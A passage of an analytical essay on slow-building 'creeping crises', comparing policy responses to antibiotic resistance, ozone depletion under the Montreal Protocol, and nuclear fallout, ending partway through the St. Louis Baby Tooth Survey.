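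In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections worldwide was resistant. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* adds that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracks. But 48% of countries sent WHO no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked systems to produce reliable figures. In 2025 Britain decided to close the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries.

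Member states adopted a new ten-year plan in May 2026 after a months-long fight over sharing medical technology, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*. Five months later, Fletcher (2026) reported in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that action lagged far behind the 2024 promises and that budget cuts were hurting the UN agencies in charge.

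### What the public knows

Most surveys suggest that people never understood antibiotic resistance well, so they may not have noticed it enough to get used to it. In 2015 WHO surveyed almost 10,000 people in 12 countries. About three-quarters thought that a person's body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant to the drug, and 64% thought antibiotics could treat colds and flu. Understanding has improved slowly in the EU, where the share of citizens who knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses rose from 36% in 2009 to 50% in 2022.

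Resistance also ranks low against other issues. In *The drivers of global attention in complex and creeping crises*, Zaman (2022) found that climate change came near the top of several global surveys of the world's main challenges, while resistance was not in the top ten of any. Some surveys of this kind offer a fixed list of answers and can miss dangers left off the list, but Zaman's other measures showed the same pattern. People searched for resistance on Google and discussed it on social media far less than climate change, and there were almost no protests about it. Political attention to resistance came in waves, while political attention to climate change was steady.

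From the late 1990s, British newspapers ran a growing number of alarmed stories about MRSA, which they called a "superbug", and the parties fought over it in the 2005 election campaign. Peter Washer and Helene Joffe studied the coverage from 1995 to 2005 and found that papers largely blamed dirty hospitals and bad management. The government had made hospitals report MRSA bloodstream infections from 2001, and in 2004 it set a target of halving them by 2008. Reported infections fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to under 3,000 in 2008–09. MRSA had been spreading for years, so the danger was hardly sudden. But it had a memorable name, an official count and someone to blame, and hospitals could reduce it by cleaning hands and isolating patients, without asking the public to give anything up.

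The MRSA campaign did much less about the overuse of antibiotics. It is an example of the risk Boin and colleagues identify in creeping crises that treating a symptom will draw attention away from the underlying threat.

### Sweden and Denmark

In 1986 Sweden became the first country to ban antibiotic growth promoters, though no outbreak of resistant disease had prompted it. In 1981 a newspaper had reported that Swedish farmers were feeding their animals about 30 tonnes of antibiotics a year. Consumers were unhappy, and the farmers' federation, worried about losing their trust, asked the government for a ban in 1984. A salmonella epidemic in 1953 that made about 9,000 people ill and killed about 90 may also have made Swedes unusually strict about food.

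At first the ban led to more diarrhoea in piglets after weaning, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat it. Farmers responded with better housing, cleaner pens and later weaning, and by the end of the 1990s Sweden was using less than half as much antibiotic in animals as before the ban.

Swedish doctors and officials acted somewhat later, after penicillin-resistant pneumococci, a common cause of pneumonia and ear infections, spread among children in the south of the country in the early 1990s. In 1995 they set up a network called Strama, which gives doctors local figures on prescribing and resistance. Between 1995 and 2004, outpatient antibiotic prescriptions fell from 536 to 410 per 1,000 people a year, and hospital admissions for the complications that untreated infections can cause did not rise. The share of pneumococci with reduced sensitivity to penicillin still grew, from 4%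 to 6%.

Denmark acted on farm antibiotics after its researchers found in the mid-1990s that many pigs and chickens carried gut bacteria resistant to vancomycin, a last-resort drug for some hospital infections. Farmers were using a close chemical relative of vancomycin, avoparcin, as a growth promoter, but not vancomycin itself. In 1994, Danish animals received about 24,000 kg of avoparcin and Danish patients about 24 kg of vancomycin. The government banned avoparcin in 1995, and by 2000 the farm industry had voluntarily stopped using all growth promoters.

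The government also set up a surveillance programme, DANMAP, in 1995. Its laboratories collect bacteria from healthy animals at slaughter, from meat on sale and from patients, and test them against the same drugs each year. The samples include harmless gut bacteria, which nearly every animal carries, so the laboratories can detect resistance before it reaches a germ that causes disease. Since 2000 a separate register, VetStat, has recorded veterinary prescriptions by farm, species and age group, so researchers can compare farmers' drug use with the resistance found in their animals.

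In chickens, the share of *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, that was resistant to vancomycin fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, it stayed at about 20% for years after the ban. Researchers found that in the pigs' bacteria, the gene for vancomycin resistance sat next to a gene for resistance to another class of antibiotics. That class includes tylosin, which farmers still fed to pigs to promote growth, so its use kept both genes common. After farmers cut back on tylosin, the share in pigs also fell to 6%. Without yearly testing, the government could easily have concluded that its ban had failed.

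Danish farmers used about half as much antibiotic per kilogram of pig in 2008 as in 1992, while producing almost 50% more pigs. WHO reviewers estimated that giving up growth promoters cost about one euro a pig. When antibiotic use crept up again, Denmark introduced a "yellow card" scheme in 2010. Farms that exceed a fixed limit get an order to cut back, followed by closer and more expensive supervision. Use in pigs fell by about a quarter between 2009 and 2011.

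However, monitoring did not always lead to control. A livestock strain of MRSA spread from a small minority of Danish pig herds in 2008 to 88% of them in 2016, even though DANMAP was tracking it. It is also unclear how many human infections the farm bans prevented. Although regulators in the United States never approved avoparcin, hospitals there had a worse problem with vancomycin-resistant bacteria because their doctors used so much vancomycin.

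Sweden and Denmark have little resistance in people by European standards. About 2% of *S. aureus* bloodstream infections there are MRSA, compared with roughly 15% across the EU and around a third or more in Greece and Romania. Much of the difference comes from hospitals testing patients and isolating carriers.

### Slowness, monitoring or interests?

The table compares the two Nordic countries with Britain and the United States, which had similar scientific evidence.

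| Country | What prompted action | Regular testing of farm bacteria | Farm industry's position | Growth promoters ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Newspaper report, 1981 | From 2000 | Asked for the ban | 1986 |
| Denmark | Resistant bacteria in livestock | From 1995 | Gave up the remaining drugs voluntarily | 1995–2000 |
| Britain | Outbreaks in the 1960s | None in 1969 | Resisted wider limits | 1971 for some drugs, 2006 for the last |
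| United States | Regulator's proposal, 1977 | From 1996 | Opposed | 2017, for drugs important in human medicine |

Resistance built up gradually in all four countries, so gradualness can't explain why one of them acted 31 years before another. Monitoring doesn't explain the order either. Sweden banned growth promoters 14 years before it began testing farm bacteria regularly, while the United States tested farm bacteria for two decades before ending the practice. Monitoring seems to have mattered more after countries acted, since it helped Denmark to find out why its first ban had not worked in pigs and to set limits for individual farms.

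The farm industry's position fits best. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to withdraw penicillin and most tetracyclines from animal feed. Farm groups and drug companies objected, and committees in Congress told the agency to wait for more research. The agency formally dropped the proposal in 2011 and instead persuaded manufacturers to take growth promotion off their labels. Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals then fell by a third in a year, which suggests farmers could have managed without much of this use earlier.

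But financial interests don't explain everything, because Swedish farmers profited from growth promoters too. They changed their minds when a newspaper showed their customers a single shocking figure. The bacteria had changed slowly, but people learned of the dangers suddenly, through the news about the feed in Sweden and the discovery in Denmark. The low cost of the remedy also helped. Four rich countries are too few to separate these causes.

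In poorer countries, lack of monitoring probably matters more. WHO found that only 36% of countries worldwide have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the main resistant bacteria and fungi. In poorer countries, the underlying cause may be lack of money, since laboratories are expensive and many of these countries also lack clean water and antibiotics.

### How experts tried to keep attention

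*The challenges experts face during creeping crises* (Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, 2024) compares WHO's strategy on antibiotic resistance with the climate strategy of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty body that runs the annual climate summits. WHO worked from the top down, through formal meetings and scientific guidance. It raised awareness of resistance and offered well-supported solutions, but had less success in getting the problem onto the global political agenda. The climate body worked more informally and across disciplines, which let a broad coalition of campaigners join in and kept politicians' attention on climate change.

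In an earlier thesis that uses interviews as well as media data, Zaman suggests why such a coalition formed around climate change but not resistance. Early climate science was vague enough for many groups to read their own concerns into it, and environmental organizations that had campaigned against nuclear power or population growth were looking for a new cause. Resistance had no comparable network to take it up, and its language remained technical. Zaman argues that polarization also helped the climate cause, because people who take sides have tied a problem to their own values and are willing to act on it. Experts on resistance avoided polarization, fearing that it would hinder an effective response.

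Nerlich (2018) describes how scientists, officials and the media portrayed an apocalyptic future without antibiotics, and notes worries that fear might not change behaviour. As far as Nerlich could tell, nobody had tried to cast doubt on resistance itself by accusing these experts of exaggerating, as happens in climate debates.

Because both dangers are slow, the comparison is good evidence that slowness alone doesn't keep a danger off the agenda. It is weaker evidence that strategy explains why climate change got more attention. The climate treaty's annual summit gives journalists and ministers a regular date, whatever its staff do, while WHO has to divide its attention among all diseases. Zaman also developed the list of conditions for global attention while studying these same two cases, so they can't be used to test it. Attention also doesn't guarantee action. Climate change has had steady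 attention but also partisan conflict, and US climate policy has shifted back and forth with each change of government. Sweden ended the use of antibiotic growth promoters with farmers' support and no lasting partisan fight.

Experts on antibiotic resistance are now borrowing an idea from climate science, an independent scientific panel. A UN advisory group recommended one in 2019, according to *Background and Rationale*, a history of the proposal. The 2024 UN declaration, quoted in Guzman's *Goals and Outputs* (2025), invited WHO and its partner agencies to set up the panel in 2025. They launched it in Abuja on 7 December 2026. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that it will have 30 independent experts and a secretariat at the UN Environment Programme in Nairobi, and that officials hope for a first plenary in 2027. The panel could help governments choose between remedies, and better data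 might persuade some finance ministries. But in Zaman's account, the effort against resistance already had solid science behind it and lacked a public movement, which a panel of experts is unlikely to create.

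## The ozone hole

Ozone is a form of oxygen that collects mostly in a layer 15 to 30 km above the ground, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. People who believe that only shocks bring action usually cite the hole in this layer, but the dates don't fit the popular version of the story very well. In that version, scientists found the hole in 1985, the news frightened everyone, and two years later governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible.

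| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone |
| March 1978 | US regulators ban CFCs in most spray cans, with effect from late 1978 and early 1979 |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, with no binding cuts |
| 16 May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin report the Antarctic loss |
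| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| End of September 1987 | A NASA-led expedition reports that chlorine is destroying the Antarctic ozone |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere too |
| 29 June 1990 | London: governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |
| 25 November 1992 | Copenhagen: they bring the date forward to 1996 |

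### Alarm about a theory

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. Molina and Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases ended up. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes round a loop:

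Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

In the autumn of 1974, newspapers reported a calculation that CFCs would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet measured any loss. Americans began buying fewer spray cans, Oregon banned CFC sprays, and a federal ban followed in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. In 1980 the European Community told its members to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% and to stop adding production capacity. These governments restricted a profitable product because of the calculation, and the US federal ban came seven years before anyone published evidence of a hole. The harm they feared was gradual, but people heard about it suddenly, and it involved a product they kept in their bathrooms.

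Alarm then faded. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the ozone layer. Its estimate fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed limiting the other uses of CFCs in 1980 but let the proposal lapse. Worldwide production, which had dipped after the spray-can bans, was rising again by 1983.

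People who worried less in 1984 than in 1979 were following the best available estimates, so what looks like normalization mostly wasn't. The spray-can ban probably also made the problem seem solved when only one use of CFCs had ended, as happens when governments treat one symptom of a creeping crisis.

At Vienna the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted every country to ban CFC sprays, and the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home. They settled for a convention on research and cooperation, and asked the UN Environment Programme to reopen talks on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target. They set that timetable two months before the news of the hole.

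### How scientists missed it

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A hundred units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. The British Antarctic Survey had taken readings at Halley Bay since 1957, and in the 1960s the October average was around 300. By October 1984 it was below 200. Today scientists count any area under 220 as part of the "hole", according to Kovac (2026) in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*.

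Most of that fall took place over roughly a decade, at about ten units a year, and October readings often varied by more than that from one year to the next. Farman's team saw the loss because they compared recent years with a fixed baseline, the average for 1957 to 1973. They were still slow, because they had a backlog of unprocessed readings and distrusted an ageing instrument until a replacement gave the same low values. They sent their paper to *Nature* in December 1984, and it was still unpublished while diplomats were negotiating in Vienna.

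A NASA satellite measured ozone over the whole planet from late 1978. Its software flagged any value under 180 units as a probable error but kept it, contrary to a well-known story that it threw the low readings away. When the flags piled up in 1984, NASA's scientists checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, where readings were about 300. The station's readings turned out to be wrong, and NASA lost months. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also found very low ozone at the Syowa station in 1982 and presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984. He had only one year of data, and few people took notice.

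All of them doubted what they saw because the models of the time predicted only a small ozone loss, mainly about 40 km up. A scientist who saw ozone fall by a third over Antarctica had good reason to suspect the instrument. The models covered reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surface of polar ice clouds, which turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones each southern spring.

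Better instruments would have found a human effect on ozone much earlier. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses climate and chemistry models to estimate when today's monitoring, had it existed from 1950, would first have distinguished a loss from natural variation. The estimate is 1957, in the tropical upper stratosphere, where the loss was smaller than elsewhere but ozone naturally varied very little. Nobody was looking for it in 1957, but this model result suggests that about 28 years passed between a detectable change and the Antarctic paper.

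Very few people had a chance to get used to the gradual loss of ozone before the news broke, because they couldn't see it and no one was reporting the yearly figures to them.

### Did the hole produce the 1987 treaty?

When talks resumed in December 1986, nobody knew what caused the hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine. Others thought that air currents were carrying ozone-poor air upwards, or that the solar cycle was producing nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. On flights into the hole in August and September 1987, NASA found that ozone fell steeply just where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. This proved that chlorine was the cause, and NASA announced it about two weeks after the signing.

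Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, denies in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole drove the treaty. The negotiators agreed not to consider the hole because its cause was unknown, and worked from models of global ozone. In his view, the achievement was that governments took precautions based on a theory, before they had proof of damage.

The historian Edward Parson largely agrees, and in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more credit to a scientific assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other bodies published in 1986. It showed that concentrations of the main CFCs in the air had almost doubled in ten years and that continued growth would cause serious ozone loss. It was also authoritative enough to keep each government from bringing its own science to the negotiations.

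Other writers think the hole mattered because it changed attitudes. Peter Morrisette argued in 1989 that it made people see a possible global catastrophe, which added to their fear of skin cancer. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin makes the subtler argument that the hole made precautionary reasoning respectable, even though the hole itself was officially excluded from discussion. The models still predicted modest losses, which on their own gave weak support for deep cuts, but the hole had shown that the models could miss something enormous. That let EPA officials argue from the amount of chlorine in the air, which was certainly rising, instead of defending a forecast of ozone loss.

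The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Benedick is a good source on what the delegates discussed but a poor one on why their governments had given them those instructions, and as a chief negotiator he has some interest in crediting the treaty to foresight. Litfin's account explains why the United States, which had asked only for a spray-can ban in 1985, proposed in late 1986 to cut CFCs by up to 95%, but other things had also changed in between. The 1986 assessment had come out, and environmental lawyers had sued the EPA and won a court-approved deadline for deciding on new limits. A treaty appealed to American companies because they faced the prospect of strict rules at home while their foreign competitors had none.

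Events in 1988 are better evidence of the hole's influence. By then scientists had shown what caused it, and the Ozone Trends Panel, a NASA-led group of more than 100 scientists, reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over the latitudes where most Americans, Europeans and Japanese live. That September the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, whose government had been among the most reluctant to act, spoke publicly about the danger. In March 1989 the European Community's members agreed to give up CFCs by the end of the century. The hole therefore probably made the 1987 treaty somewhat more ambitious and contributed much more to the tougher rules of 1990. By 1990 governments already had a treaty to strengthen, and that kind of preparation helps when a policy window opens.

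### Substitutes, costs and skin cancer

The common account that the chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, changed sides because it had profitable substitutes ready is only partly right. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. In 1986 it said it could bring some to market in about five years if the price was right, and that September the American industry's lobby group accepted an international limit on growth. The likely substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so DuPont could sell them only if governments took CFCs off the market.

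Three US senators had asked DuPont to honour its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if science showed them to be dangerous. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman refused, writing that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop. The new evidence explains this reversal better than the cost of substitutes, which can't have changed much in twenty days. Still, DuPont could afford to stop, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it had a head start on the replacements.

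CFCs also had few producers. A couple of dozen companies in the United States and the European Community made about three-quarters of the world's supply, so a deal among a few governments covered most production.

Then there was the price. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, drew on an EPA analysis from the time of the Protocol. It put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, over more than a century. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefit would still have been $1,363 billion. That is 65 dollars for every dollar spent, with no help from anyone else:

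1,363 ÷ 21 ≈ 65

The estimated benefits depend heavily on the value the EPA put on a life and on how it weighed deaths in the distant future. But even if the estimate was 20 times too high, the benefits of acting alone would have been more than three times the costs. A government in that position has no reason to free-ride, unlike one deciding whether to cut carbon dioxide.

Fear of skin cancer also mattered politically. People already knew the danger of ultraviolet light from the beach, and it threatened them personally. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sun cream over a treaty. Critics wore sunglasses to press conferences, and the episode weakened the officials who wanted a softer American position.

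These explanations account well for how easy agreement was, but less well for its timing. The producers were also few and the public also feared skin cancer in 1980, when the EPA's proposal was making no progress. The new factors in 1986 and 1987 were a scientific assessment, a legal deadline, an industry that saw a way to develop substitutes, and an ozone hole that nobody could explain. They arrived so close together that we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

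### How governments tighten the treaty

The first targets were modest. Rich countries would freeze their use of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. They would freeze their use of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries with low use could wait ten years.

Halving emissions would not have been enough, because CFCs last so long in the air. The amount in the atmosphere changes each year by

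emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

CFC-12 lasts about 100 years, so about 1% of it disappears each year. In the mid-1980s its concentration was growing by about 4.5% a year, so emissions must have been about 5.5% of the amount already in the atmosphere. To stop the growth, emissions had to fall to 1%, a cut of roughly 80%; the EPA estimated about 85%. Under the cuts agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, chlorine would have kept rising, so the Protocol's success depended on what governments did with it next.

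The machinery works as follows.

1. **Assessment.** Under Article 6, the parties review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, on the effects of ozone loss, and on technology and cost. Engineers from the industries concerned sit on the technology panel and advise which uses can switch, and when. The panels report on schedule whether or not anyone is worried. For 2026, NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, set out a timetable of second drafts by the end of January, outside review in April, a final meeting in Geneva in July and a full report by 31 December.
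2. **Adjustment.** The parties meet every year. For a chemical already on the list, they can change the dates and percentages without a new treaty. They try for consensus, and failing that they can vote by a two-thirds majority that must include most rich and most developing countries. Article 2.9(d), which *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes, makes these decisions binding on all parties, normally six months after the official notice. A government that dislikes the result can leave the treaty, but it can't simply decline to ratify the change.
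3. **Amendment.** Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.
4. **Trade.** Parties may not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty or, after a few years, sell to them. They also agreed to stop importing products such as refrigerators that contain the chemicals. A country that stayed out risked losing its customers and its supplies.
5. **Money.** At London in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching in developing ones. An executive committee manages it, and, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes, UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects.

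At the London meeting, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day, but the amendment took longer to enter into force because enough countries had to ratify it first. The adjustments, which phased out CFC production by 2000, entered into force a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which covered other chemicals, followed in August 1992. The adjustments adopted at Copenhagen also entered into force first, on 22 September 1993 according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and the amendment did so in June 1994.

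The table gives the targets for rich countries. "End" means an end to production and use apart from small exemptions.

| Chemical | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Cut by 50% from 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
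| HCFCs (a weaker substitute for CFCs) | None | None | Cap from 1996, end by 2030 |

Later changes were often small and drew little attention outside the industry. In 1995, for example, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered every party's HCFC limit by cutting a percentage in the cap's formula from 3.1 to 2.8.

Funding and trade concerns brought in the countries with the least reason to join. China and India stayed out at first because they had caused little of the damage and wanted refrigerators. At London, the parties offered a fund of $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if both joined. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* also added "the developmental needs of developing countries" to the considerations in the preamble. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported refrigerators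 and cars, also joined in 1992, probably in part to protect its exports.

Public interest in ozone had largely faded by the 2000s, but in 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs. In 2016, in Kigali, they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Alarm can't explain these steps, so they are the best evidence in the ozone case that institutions can keep acting on a slow danger after the public has stopped thinking about it. It helped that each step was cheap and that some producers stood to gain from the next generation of chemicals.

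### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The newest assessment is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a joint product of WMO and the UN Environment Programme. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back from their peak around 2000.

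The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole made it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, though it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000, according to NOAA (2026). Someone who judged the treaty by the latest hole would have been reassured in 2025 and alarmed in 2026, in both cases because of the weather. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking at the pattern of recovery across heights and months, and concluded with high confidence that the fall in chemicals was the main cause of the recovery.

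Some of the remaining problems come from gaps in the rules. The Protocol exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material, because negotiators expected that little would leak and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a *Nature Communications* study which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6% escapes instead of the assumed 0.5%, and that recovery over the middle latitudes could come seven years late, around 2073. That date is later than the assessment's 2040 for most of the world, probably because the study measures recovery by when chlorine in the air returns to its 1980 level, which takes longer than the recovery of the ozone itself.

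The treaty also depends on monitoring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Large parts of the world have no stations that could detect such a rise. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, but the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

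## The first nuclear tests and fallout

Unlike global warming or antibiotic resistance, the atomic bomb arrived all at once. Almost nobody outside the secret Manhattan Project knew of it before 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced that the United States had used one on Hiroshima. Despite this sudden danger, the nuclear powers took 18 years to agree on a binding limit, and part of the pressure for it came from fallout, a harm that built up slowly.

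### Shock without much worry

The first reaction to the atomic bomb was dread. In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) describes how, within two days of the Hiroshima bombing, the *Milwaukee Journal* had printed a map of Milwaukee with circles showing the extent of Hiroshima's destruction. A New York woman who had just given birth wrote that she had spent most of the week in tears.

Opinion polls from those months were more mixed. Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Japanese cities. According to Gallup's trend data, 69% called the bomb's development a good thing in September 1945, but 55% did by 1947. Yet Time reported alongside the 1947 figure that support for making more bombs had risen from 61% to 70%. A poll taken two months after the war, which Lyons cites in *The Gallup Brain*, found that 53% believed the country could develop a protection against atomic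 bombs.

The best evidence on worry comes from national surveys in June and August 1946, which Eberhart (1947) summarized. About 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. But half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason that made the bomb sound harmless, such as that no other country could build one. Most said there was no point worrying about something they couldn't control, or that it was the government's job. One man compared living with the bomb to living in an earthquake zone.

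The surveys began ten months after Hiroshima, so they can't show whether people were more worried at first. Either people got used to a sudden danger in under a year, or most never worried about it even though 98% knew of it, and the frog story predicts neither outcome.

### The scientists' campaign and the Baruch Plan

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted an international body to control atomic energy, and they set out to frighten the public into demanding one. The chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article by telling readers that he was writing to frighten them. A Chicago radio programme described the city after an atomic attack, with nobody left to bury the dead. Boyer records that the office manager of one scientists' group told a speaker to "scare them a little."

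By 1951 Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the movement's magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the campaign had backfired. In his view, people had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation was the solution, so they wanted more bombs. Boyer agrees, and attributes public support for the hydrogen bomb partly to the scientists' campaign. That is hard to establish, because the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Korean War would have had the same effect anyway. Still, the 1947 polls show that people can want more of a weapon even as their doubts about it grow.

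Officials took the idea of international control seriously. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, published the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The report, offered as "a place to begin", proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the Authority had treated so that it would not explode, though this treatment turned out not to work. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

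Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days after his speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss enforcement. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes that neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the next six months. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended its chances, since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

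Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that the failure to agree on international control of atomic weapons had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Whichever side moved first would lose its advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin regarded as vital to his country's survival. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and Stalin was already building a bomb. Public opinion didn't help much either. In October 1945, 67% of Americans wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council, and a month earlier around 70% had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb.

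People wanted the result but opposed the steps towards it. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union is enough to explain the failure to achieve it, and more alarm would probably not have changed the outcome. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, because a form of lithium in the fuel that they had assumed would contribute almost nothing also reacted. The explosion sucked up pulverized coral, which came down as radioactive ash over thousands of square kilometres. More than 200 Marshall Islanders were in its path, and the US Navy took two to three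 days to evacuate them.

When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was about 130 km away, outside the announced danger zone. White ash fell on its crew of 23 for hours. They reached port two weeks later with burns and radiation sickness, carrying fish to be sold. Japanese inspectors began checking tuna with Geiger counters and destroyed large amounts of it. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. By August 1955 more than 30 million people, about a third of Japan's population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

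The Bravo test meets nearly every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was also a warning shot, because it killed and injured few people compared with the harm it foreshadowed. Bravo raised public alarm only slowly in the United States. In 1955 only 17% of Americans polled could explain what fallout was, but by 1957 about half thought it was a real danger.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

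A large hydrogen bomb throws debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for a year or more while winds carry it around the hemisphere. It then comes down, mostly in rain. The debris includes strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to cows, and through their milk into children's growing bones and teeth.

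Doctors can't take bone from healthy children, but children shed their baby teeth, which retain calcium and strontium absorbed while the teeth were forming, before birth and in infancy. In December 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis began collecting them. The organizers' booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, described the teeth children were then shedding as "irreplaceable" because they dated from the early years of testing. The physician Louise Reiss ran the collection. Parents mailed each tooth with a card of information about the child, and volunteers sorted them. The Missouri Encyclopedia describes "Tooth Roundups" in schools and a laboratory, working from 1961, whose radiation counter was shielded by steel plates from a First World War battleship. Steel made before 1945 contains no fallout that would disturb the count. The survey eventually gathered more than 300,000 teeth,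 according to the St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008).

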